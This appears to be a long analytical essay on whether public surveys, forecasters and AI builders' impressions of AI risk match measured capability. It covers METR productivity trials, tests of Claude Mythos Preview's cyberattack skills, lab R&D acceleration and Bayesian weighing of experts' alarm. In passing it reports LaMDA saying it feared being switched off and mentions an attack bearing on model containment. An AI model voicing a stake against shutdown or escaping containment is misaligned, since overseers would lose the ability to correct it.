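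Portfolio argues that the fourth survey shows there was more than media panic behind the warnings of September 2026. The timing supports this, because half of these researchers had put the risk at 10% or more some 21 months before Jacob Coxon resigned. But the survey can't show how they reacted to anything in 2025 or 2026, when the index rose fastest. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Comparing that with the 34% from December 2024 wouldn't show that concern had risen, because the two surveys used different questions. Someone who thinks slower progress would be ideal may still oppose a policy to bring it about.

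### How much the wording matters

Small changes in wording can change researchers' answers more than a year of progress in AI does. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents in what year machine intelligence would become 50% likely, and the other half how likely it would be by certain years. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's implied 34. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys.

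This makes the 2047 estimate fragile, but it doesn't cancel the shift, because AI Impacts averaged the two forms in every survey. Even the longer wait of 34 years was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022.

There is an even larger gap between researchers' forecasts for occupations and for tasks. In 2023 they estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116, 69 years after their date for every task. In 2024 the gap was still 56 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't.

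The extinction questions have a similar flaw. In a preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) compared the general question with a narrower one about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the general one, yet its median estimate was 10% in both 2022 and 2023, against 5% for the general question. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

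Grace and colleagues also cite an extreme case from a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI. The graduates' estimates were nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed. Still, one would expect roughly this much instability if people had to turn a feeling of unease into a number.

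### What critics say about the surveys

Several researchers think the surveys exaggerate their colleagues' alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, who declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He objected that many were written from the viewpoint of people who fear extinction, and that some required respondents to assume that machine intelligence will exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had left out the conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior people with less email were more likely to reply. Others distrust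 the survey's funding, because AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that considers AI a major threat to humanity.

Katja Grace defends the survey's method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts paid people to reply, typically $50, so that it would hear from more than enthusiasts. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. Only 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so there can't have been many safety researchers among them.

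Her best evidence concerns people who had thought about that subject "very little" or "a little". Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, which strongly counters the charge that worried activists produced the result. But it also supports Dietterich's doubt that most respondents perform a careful risk analysis, because a 5% estimate from someone who can't remember ever thinking about the danger is a first impression.

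Grace also admits that respondents may have been thinking of outcomes other than literal extinction, since the question covers disempowerment too, and that non-response bias is hard to rule out. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. When AI Impacts asked people who had refused the 2024 survey why, only twelve replied, and two of them mentioned objections to what such research might lead to. Bias could also go in the other direction, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

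Most of these criticisms matter less for tracking changes over time than for the headline figure. If the wording raises everyone's estimate by three points in every survey, the change from one survey to the next is still correct. The same is true of any bias from the funding or the missing ethics conferences. A bias creates a false trend only if it changes, and the most likely source of such a change is non-response, because the response rate has fallen at every survey and is now less than half its 2016 level. If the people who stopped replying were mainly the less worried ones, that alone could produce a rise of four percentage points. The fourth survey may also have missed the people closest to the strongest models, because the leading companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find respondents.

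### Forecasters

People who predict AI progress as a hobby or a profession have mostly published series of dates for advanced AI, not probabilities of harm. These series can't directly show whether concern has risen, but they show whether people who follow AI closely found its progress faster or slower than they had expected.

Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus have long been predicting when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear, and they can revise their forecasts. To count, a single system must pass several tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast moved later while the index rose quickly. On 26 July, the median was 23 August 2028.

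A date can slip like this without anyone becoming less impressed by AI. Suppose a forecaster in August 2025 saw a 30% chance of success in each coming year. The chance of success within two years was then 51% (1 − 0.7²), so his median was about August 2027. If nothing has succeeded a year later and he still thinks 30% a year is right, his median moves to about August 2028. He would have had to raise his yearly figure to keep the date the same, so the slip does mean that a year of fast progress on benchmarks didn't raise it enough. The rules may be partly responsible, because a system could be good enough to pass all the tests long before anybody runs them.

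Over a longer period, Metaculus forecasters have moved their predicted dates for general AI earlier, as expected. Grace and colleagues cite median forecasts of 2039, made in 2023, and 2031, made in 2025. In July 2026 the median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. If all three figures come from the same question, fast progress surprised forecasters up to 2025 but not afterwards.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a more formal exercise, in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month and compares their answers with the general public's. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. In the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence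 exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The survey used a demanding definition, under which the AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The forecast is 2032 on Metaculus, 2042 among the AI Impacts researchers and 2050 among the institute's experts. These dates can't be read as a trend, because each group used a different definition.

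The institute's questions also need careful reading. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) criticised how the institute had reported three scenarios for 2030. The institute had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for reality, but it presented the average answer for "rapid progress", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities, since an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute has since corrected the wording.

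In late spring 2026 the institute also asked its forecasters how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The article's answer to whether AI will kill us all was "probably not", but with odds that remain worryingly high. Asking such a question every few months would be a far better test of whether concern rises with capability than any of the dates.

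### Few surveys, and progress that some people expected

Five Pew surveys have four intervals between them, and concern jumped in one. A jump at random would have had a one-in-four chance of falling in the interval when GPT-4 was released. The extinction question in the AI Impacts surveys has only two intervals. With so few, almost anything else that changed after 2022, such as distrust of technology companies or the arrival of chatbots at work, would fit the figures as well as capability does.

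In the surveys, public concern has not risen in step with AI capability, particularly since mid-2024. Researchers' estimates of extinction risk also did not rise sharply when ChatGPT appeared, although several famous researchers changed their minds that year.

Flat concern can still be reasonable if people expected the progress. Suppose, with invented figures, that two researchers in 2023 agree that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if progress over the next three years is rapid and 2% if it is slow. One thinks rapid progress is 50% likely, so her estimate is 6%. The other thinks it is 95% likely, so his is 9.6%. If progress then turns out to be rapid, both should say 10%, a rise of 4 percentage points for her and 0.4 for him. He would look indifferent to the advance in a survey, even though his first estimate had already accounted for nearly all of it.

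Before 2025, volunteers predicted that year's AI progress in a survey by AI Digest, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, so higher benchmark scores in 2025 gave them little reason to become more worried than they already were.

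This defence fits the AI researchers of 2023 less well, because they brought their dates forward by 13 years, so they had been surprised. The missing deadline in the extinction question better explains their flat estimates. The defence doesn't fit the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel either, since the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

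It fits the public worst. Portfolio reports that ordinary people expected less progress than experts did in 71% of the panel's forecasts. If they had followed the benchmarks, they should have been more surprised than the experts, and many would have had reason to change their answers. Most people probably never noticed the progress, because a chatbot that scores 150 on the index writes much the same email as one that scores 130. The volunteers who were right about the benchmarks overestimated how prominent AI would become in the public's mind, so they seem to have overlooked this.

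## How well do builders' own impressions match what measurements show?

Most opinions about AI risk can't be checked for decades, if ever. But when a programmer says AI has made him faster, or the head of an AI company says progress sped up over the summer, researchers can compare the claim with measurements. An engineer who misjudges what AI can do today is a poor guide to what it will do next, although judging its current abilities accurately doesn't guarantee a good estimate of risk.

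### Programmers who thought they were faster

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial of AI tools for programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free to work without AI if they didn't expect it to help.

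| | Change in time taken when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80. The machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, were further off.

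The trial is better evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect than that AI slowed them down. The confidence interval for the measured change in completion time ran from +2% to +39%, so the true slowdown could have been tiny, but the developers' estimate of −20% was far outside that range. The developers also recorded their own times, but any bias in AI's favor would have made a slowdown look smaller.

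Becker and colleagues tested 21 possible reasons for the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings, and found evidence for five. It is less clear why the developers didn't notice the slowdown. They did each job only once, either with AI or without, so they had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Perhaps using AI also took less effort, which made the work feel faster.

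The result applies to a narrow group of developers. Their projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and they already knew the code well, which left less for AI to contribute. Beginners who feel that the same tools make them faster may be right.

### Why the follow-up found something different

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time taken by 18% among the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by 4% among the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals included zero.

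AI tools had improved by then, and many programmers had begun to use coding agents. But the developers' enthusiasm for AI also distorted the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. One developer completed none of the tasks for which the coin toss had ruled out AI.

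Holding jobs back from the experiment can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI would save 60% of the time on three of them and nothing on the other seven. The average saving across all ten is 18%, but if she keeps those three out of the experiment, METR will measure a saving of zero.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, but calls its data very weak evidence of the speed-up's size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a later analysis of the data, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, with a range of 5% to 25% depending on the jobs and developers.

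The developers may have been better at noticing that AI tools had improved than at judging how much time the tools saved. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first trial accepted that AI might have slowed the work down a few months earlier but found this much harder to believe of the newer models. The second experiment supports that impression. METR relied partly on conversations with participants to conclude that AI was helping them more in early 2026 than a year before. In May, METR (2026) described surveys as a useful complement to other evidence, but a flawed one because people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately.

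### The alarm over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it was too powerful for general release, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a post on 9 April, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, gave three reasons for thinking the announcement overblown (listed in AIFans' *Gary Marcus*).

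The UK government's AI Security Institute, which had been testing AI models' hacking skills since 2023, then tested Mythos Preview. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

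The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run real one, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The model also failed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment. A month later, however, a newer version completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

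The institute had also shortened its estimate of how long AI's hacking ability takes to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, though it was unclear whether this was the start of a new trend or a single jump.

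The alarm returned in May, when METR estimated Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. ClawdBytes (2026) describes forecasters worrying that the model had broken METR's measuring tool. Marcus's reply, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, pointed out that the model was close to the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. PulseAugur's summary of his case, *Gary Marcus*, lists other objections: a 50% success rate is a low standard, software tasks are a narrow sample of human work, and some of the gains may come from conventional programs attached to the model.

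The objection about attached programs matters a great deal for theories of how AI works but hardly at all for risk, because a system that can break into a bank is just as dangerous if it is a language model with conventional software attached.

Marcus's point about the trend is compatible with the institute's results, because a large jump in one skill barely moves a general index. Suppose an index is the average of 20 tests, and a typical new model gains 5 points on each. A model that gains 30 points on the hacking test and 5 on each of the others raises the average by 6.25 points instead of 5, a difference that would be hard to distinguish from noise. Epoch AI's method is more complicated than an average, but the same thing can happen.

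Security staff had good reason to be alarmed by Mythos Preview. Its hacking results were much weaker grounds for concluding that AI had leapt ahead at everything, though even the general trend is open to interpretation. Zvi grants that, judging by public models alone, one can argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same.

### Did AI speed up in the summer of 2026?

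In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the attack on Hugging Face, which is evidence about the models' tendencies and containment. The other was the claim that AI capabilities had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors.

Anthropic's technical documents were more restrained. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a public document from the company in August described AI's boost to its research as large but short of a doubling. A private version said the speed-up might plausibly exceed twofold. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and its system card (the technical report published with a model) put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi.

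Outsiders had little sign of any acceleration. The best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising at about the same rate as it had since 2024. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam also examined OpenAI's figures on how often its models completed real research tasks without human help. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes, and July's results were similar to the average for the year so far. A rule of thumb based on the index would predict about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly 16 times as long. Naam estimated that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but admitted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

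In November, METR published the first outside check of Amodei's claim. Its staff had worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, with access to test results for unreleased models. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
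| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic | About 2 times, but perhaps 1.3 or 3 |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method of analysis.

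These figures support Amodei on the direction of change at his own company. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which fits his explanation, though it thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. His timing is harder to confirm, because METR measured the faster pace from October 2025, not from the following summer. He also said that AI's growing role in building its successors was starting to happen across the industry, but METR's estimate for the industry is only 1.4 times.

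Naam could be right about his evidence as well. He was asking how well OpenAI's models do research without help, while METR was measuring how fast Anthropic's models improve when people and AI work together. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them. Marcus had made a similar distinction in June in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, arguing that the company had shown only faster coding under human control. But even under human control, faster coding can shorten the time available for safety research, which worried Amodei.

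The one serious weakness in METR's check is that the public has to trust METR's judgement about a company whose chief executive made the original claim. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR's judgement is easier to trust because it took no payment and because, Zvi says, its team had not expected much acceleration. Even Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees that AI is speeding up research, says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

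#### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls in October, users of the strongest internal model estimated that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was double the figure staff had reported a few months earlier with another model. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

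Both figures could still be roughly right. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and staff spend 50 of them waiting for computers to train a model. If AI makes the staff 12 times as fast at everything else, the other 50 days shrink to about 4. The project then takes 54 days, which is only 1.85 times as fast. The figures also have different baselines. The staff compared working with AI to working without it, while METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace in an earlier period, when its researchers already had some help from AI.

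The developers in the 2025 trial estimated the same quantity that METR measured, so a difference in quantities can't explain their error. An engineer's honest impression that everything is now 12 times faster could easily frighten an audience that takes it to mean AI is improving 12 times as fast.

### A false alarm: Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning it could feel. He had been talking to it since the previous autumn to check whether it used discriminatory language. When he asked what it was afraid of, it replied that it had a deep fear of being switched off. Lemoine looked for a lawyer to represent it. Google put him on leave, said the evidence didn't support his claim, and dismissed him in July.

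LaMDA's answers were poor evidence of feelings, because a program trained on huge amounts of human writing would produce such sentences whether it felt anything or not. Lemoine also asked leading questions. In the transcript he published, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true.

No accepted test of sentience exists, so nobody could show by measurement that Google engineer Blake Lemoine was wrong when he said LaMDA was sentient. But his alarm didn't follow any large advance in what AI could do. LaMDA was an unusually fluent chatbot that Google had first shown in 2021, and other companies had similar language models.

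Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a senior researcher at Google, had also talked to LaMDA. He wrote in *The Economist* that he had felt the ground shift under his feet, and that it increasingly seemed as if he were talking to something intelligent. Yet he was among those who examined Lemoine's claim and rejected it. Both experts reacted strongly to LaMDA but drew different conclusions, so the strength of their reactions can't explain why one conclusion was mistaken and the other more careful.

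Lemoine's experience, like that of Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary in the 1960s, was better evidence about how people would react to chatbots than about the chatbots themselves. Five months after he went public, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and millions of people found out how convincing a chatbot could be.

### When people reacted too little

People notice false alarms more easily than cases where they should have been alarmed but weren't. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach roughly 13% by June 2022. At the end of that month, Google announced a model that scored 50%.

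The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern in a larger group. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts predicted both near-term events and the chance of human extinction. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

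#### Were the more worried forecasters more accurate?

The median AI expert in the tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. If greater worry came from a better understanding of AI, the more worried forecasters should also have predicted its near-term progress better.

The institute checked this in a 2025 follow-up. The experts, who were the more worried group, had been less wrong on four questions about AI benchmarks. They had given what actually happened an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. But across all the topics in the tournament, neither group was clearly more accurate, and the institute found no clear relation between forecasters' near-term accuracy and how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was.

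The benchmark results don't prove that worried people are better at predicting AI progress. They also mean that superforecasters who are calm about AI can't cite their excellent record on elections and wars as proof that the danger is small. But the test was not very sensitive, because most people underestimated AI, which left only small differences in accuracy to compare with their worry. Benchmarks also measure only capability, which is one part of the risk.

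#### The supposed slowdown of 2025

In 2025, many people who followed AI professionally thought progress was slowing. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) points out that the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured rose about fourfold that year, from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes. The improvement was mainly in coding agents, which most journalists and politicians never use.

Those who did notice soon got used to the gains. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that abilities that would have seemed startling a year earlier had become footnotes in product updates, making it hard to keep an accurate sense of how fast AI was improving. If they are right, people who see every new version may be slow to notice how much has changed, and someone who returns to AI after a year away may have a more accurate reaction than they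 do.

Reactions can also come late and suddenly. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, recounts that in October 2025 Andrej Karpathy was dismissing AI's output as slop, and that by December he was comparing its effect on programming to an earthquake. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast *80,000 Hours*, later admitted that he had been wrong to think AI was in a slump. Both Twyman and Wiblin connect the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November. METR estimated the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, about two-thirds longer than the 2 hours 53 minutes above, but the uncertainty was so wide that the two models might have been equally good.

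A steady improvement in reliability can feel sudden and dramatic if it crosses the point at which a tool becomes useful. Suppose a programming job has 20 steps, and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of such jobs (0.95²⁰), so a programmer has to watch it constantly. At 99% a step it finishes 82%, and she can leave it unattended. A test of single steps would record a gain of four percentage points. If this is what happened in late 2025, Karpathy's astonishment accurately reflected the change in his own work but not how fast the models were improving.

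### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the episodes by the strength of the reaction and the size of the measured change. It leaves out the METR trials because they tested programmers' beliefs about their own speed.

| | Large measured change | Small measured change |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong reaction** | Mythos Preview judged by its hacking (2026); acceleration at Anthropic (2026, size uncertain) | LaMDA (2022); Mythos Preview judged by a general index (2026) |
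| **Weak reaction** | MATH scores (2021–22); coding agents for most of 2025 | Routine model releases that nobody wrote about |

Mythos Preview is in two cells because whether an observer's alarm matched the measurements depends on what the observer was alarmed about. A reaction to "AI progress" can't be scored until someone specifies which kind of progress.

The table can't establish that builders' reactions are right about half the time, as a count of its cells would suggest, because people remember episodes in which someone panicked or something important happened. The bottom right cell, for episodes with neither, should contain most of the history of AI, but it has no named cases.

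Leaving that cell empty can make reactions look worse than useless. Suppose 20 of 200 new models were large advances, and experts reacted strongly to one model in ten, at random.

| Invented figures | Large advance | Small advance |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong reaction** | 2 | 18 |
| **Weak reaction** | 18 | 162 |

A strong reaction doesn't help identify large advances here, since 10% of the models that provoked one were large advances, and so were 10% of the rest. But if everyone forgets the 162 models that provoked weak reactions and were not large advances, only 10% of the remembered strong reactions go with a large advance, while all of the remembered weak ones do. A historian with that sample would wrongly think experts were more alarmed by small advances than by large ones.

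Selective memory can also make experts seem more accurate than they were. After AI has advanced a lot, journalists look up the people who gave early warnings, but have little reason to look up those who were just as alarmed by a model that came to nothing. Lemoine is remembered partly because his claim was so strange, but a researcher who told her colleagues in 2022 that some now-forgotten model was about to change everything would not be in any table. Since the two biases work in opposite directions and nobody knows how large either is, the remembered cases show that builders can be right or wrong in either direction, but not how often.

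## When should a researcher's fear or excitement change someone else's estimate?

Someone who hears an AI researcher say she is terrified has to decide how much, if at all, to change his own estimate of the danger, without knowing how often such reactions turn out to be right. Scholars have long argued about the similar question of whether governments should give any weight to emotions when they regulate risks. They mostly had frightened citizens and calm experts in mind, so their arguments need some adapting when the experts are frightened.

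### Three views of emotion and risk

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people with strong emotions about an outcome think about how bad it would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. In the summer of 2001, for example, a news search found 940 references to shark attacks in a month, and new regulations followed, although nobody had reliable evidence that attacks had become more common. Hope can have the same effect, as when people buy lottery tickets because they are picturing the prize. Sunstein thinks elected politicians will often give in to excessive fear, so he wants specialists partly insulated from politics to review their proposals. He would still accept a cheap measure that relieved fear if information had failed to, because fear is itself a harm.

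Sunstein's remedy assumes that specialists see risk more clearly than the public. Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and two colleagues object in *Fear of Democracy* that people perceive risks in ways that fit their view of how society should work, and that this helps explain why experts disagree with each other. The objection is especially serious for AI, because some of the most frightened people are the specialists Sunstein would consult. Sunstein also concedes in a footnote that people who can't assign a probability to a harm may do well to focus on the worst case. Nobody has a reliable probability for human extinction from AI, so that risk may fall under his exception.

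Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks emotions can reveal morally important features of a risk. In *Uncertainty, Risk and Moral Emotions*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, she writes that indignation can point to a risk that people face against their will, sympathy to an unfair division of risks and benefits, and enthusiasm to a real benefit. She criticises policymakers who ignore the public's emotions and those who obey them without debate, as she thinks Germany did when it decided to give up nuclear power straight after the 2011 Fukushima accident. She wants people to discuss the concerns behind their emotions.

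It is hard to tell an emotion that reveals something from one that only expresses what the person already believed. Replying to a critic who raised this problem, Roeser (2020) argues in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* that emotions are fallible, but so are observation and logic. She says people should check their emotions against facts, arguments and other people's views, and adds that agreement may be more misleading than disagreement because it can hide groupthink. Her reply doesn't provide a way to test a particular emotion, and frightened colleagues could follow her advice and still reassure each other that they were right.

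Roeser, in *Ethical intuitions about risks*, calls intuitions a legitimate guide to whether a risk is morally acceptable but a bad guide to its size, and doesn't claim that emotions measure probability. Suppose an engineer is indignant that a few companies are taking a 1% risk with everyone's lives. Her indignation might persuade a listener that this risk is unacceptable when nobody has asked the people exposed to it, and he might then support a pause in AI development, but it gives him no reason to raise his estimate above 1%.

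Paul Slovic thinks feeling and analysis need each other. In the paper that described the toxicologists' quick ratings, he and his colleagues argue that nobody can use analysis rationally without some guidance from feeling. They cite the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who found that people with certain kinds of brain damage lacked the feelings that normally come with imagining an outcome, and made worse decisions.

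Slovic and colleagues also show how feelings can mislead experts. Among forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, 41% refused to discharge a patient when they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, but only 21% refused when they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. The first wording seems to have made them picture violent patients. A warning that AI has a "one in ten" chance of killing everyone may likewise frighten people more than "10%" would.

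In *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's work, Sunstein (2001) objects that sensible law will follow statistical evidence rather than ordinary people. That is good advice about pesticides, but there are no statistics on AI catastrophes. A more damaging objection is that Slovic's view doesn't settle whether to trust feeling or analysis when they conflict. Damasio's patients are evidence that people decide badly without feelings, but not that a terrified researcher estimates a probability better than a mildly worried one.

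### Alarm as testimony

A listener can treat a researcher's alarm as testimony and ask how much more likely she would be to feel it if the danger were real than if it were not. None of the positions above implies that the strength of her fear matches the size of the danger.

Suppose, with invented figures, that someone thinks a new AI model has a 5% chance of containing a dangerous flaw its developer has missed. A researcher who has worked with the model is alarmed. He thinks she would be alarmed in 60% of cases with such a flaw and 20% of cases without one. Her alarm is therefore three times as likely if the flaw exists.

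To update his estimate, he turns 5% into odds of 1 to 19 and multiplies those odds by 3. The new odds are 3 to 19, a probability of 3/22, or about 14%.

He then learns that a second researcher is also alarmed. If she is equally reliable and reached her view independently, he multiplies the odds by 3 again. But if she belongs to the same circle and already knew that her colleague was afraid, she might be alarmed in 90% of cases where there was a flaw and 75% of cases where there wasn't, so he would multiply the odds by only 1.2.

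| What the listener has heard | Odds of a flaw | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One alarm | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Two independent alarms | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| Two alarms from the same circle | 3.6 to 19 | 16% |

The second researcher adds 18 percentage points in one case and 2 in the other, even if she is equally frightened in both.

The listener also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the first researcher is alarmed by an incident that the listener has already read about and raised his estimate because of, he should apply a smaller factor, because he learns from her only how an expert interprets the incident.

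When a researcher knows more than someone else, her estimate is a reason for him to move towards it, but he may reasonably stop short of adopting it. The economist Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people can't disagree if they have the same starting beliefs, know each other's current estimates and know that both are rational. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that this result may not apply to real disputes, because people start from different beliefs and can't easily know each other's honest estimates.

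### What makes alarm stronger or weaker evidence

A researcher's fear or excitement should change a listener's estimate more when it rests on private evidence, because the listener hasn't already taken that evidence into account. Alarm from a researcher who has read the logs of an unpublished test can therefore be more informative than alarm from one who has read the same news as the listener.

A listener's estimate can also rise when the speaker makes a sacrifice, such as resigning. Suppose that 12% of researchers would resign over a flaw that was real, and 2% over one that wasn't. A resignation then multiplies the odds that the flaw is real by 6, which raises the listener's estimate from 5% to 24%. But this works only if people are less likely to resign when their evidence is weak than when it is strong. Someone who was already convinced of the danger before she joined the company might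 resign whatever she found there. Her resignation would show that she was sincere, but it would be little evidence of a flaw in the model.

A record of accurate forecasts is another reason for a higher factor, at least for claims like the ones she got right. It helps less with extinction, because in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people's accuracy about the near future showed no clear relation to their estimates of long-term catastrophe.

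Shared sources lower the factor, as the second researcher's case showed, and in an information cascade they can lower it to 1. Alarm about matters outside the speaker's field also deserves less weight. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which financial analysts judged unfamiliar stocks by their overall attitude to them, so a stock they liked seemed both profitable and safe. With familiar stocks, they expected higher returns to come with higher risk. An AI researcher who discusses engineered viruses may likewise be judging the risk by overall attitude.

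Sharp (2026) uses this argument against the September warnings in *Some of All Fears*. He points out that biological weapons are very hard to make, that launching nuclear weapons requires several people, and that most large banks keep backups disconnected from any network. These are good challenges to anyone who predicts extinction. But Sharp calls himself a relative outsider to technology, so his confidence that people could stop a rogue AI should also carry less weight.

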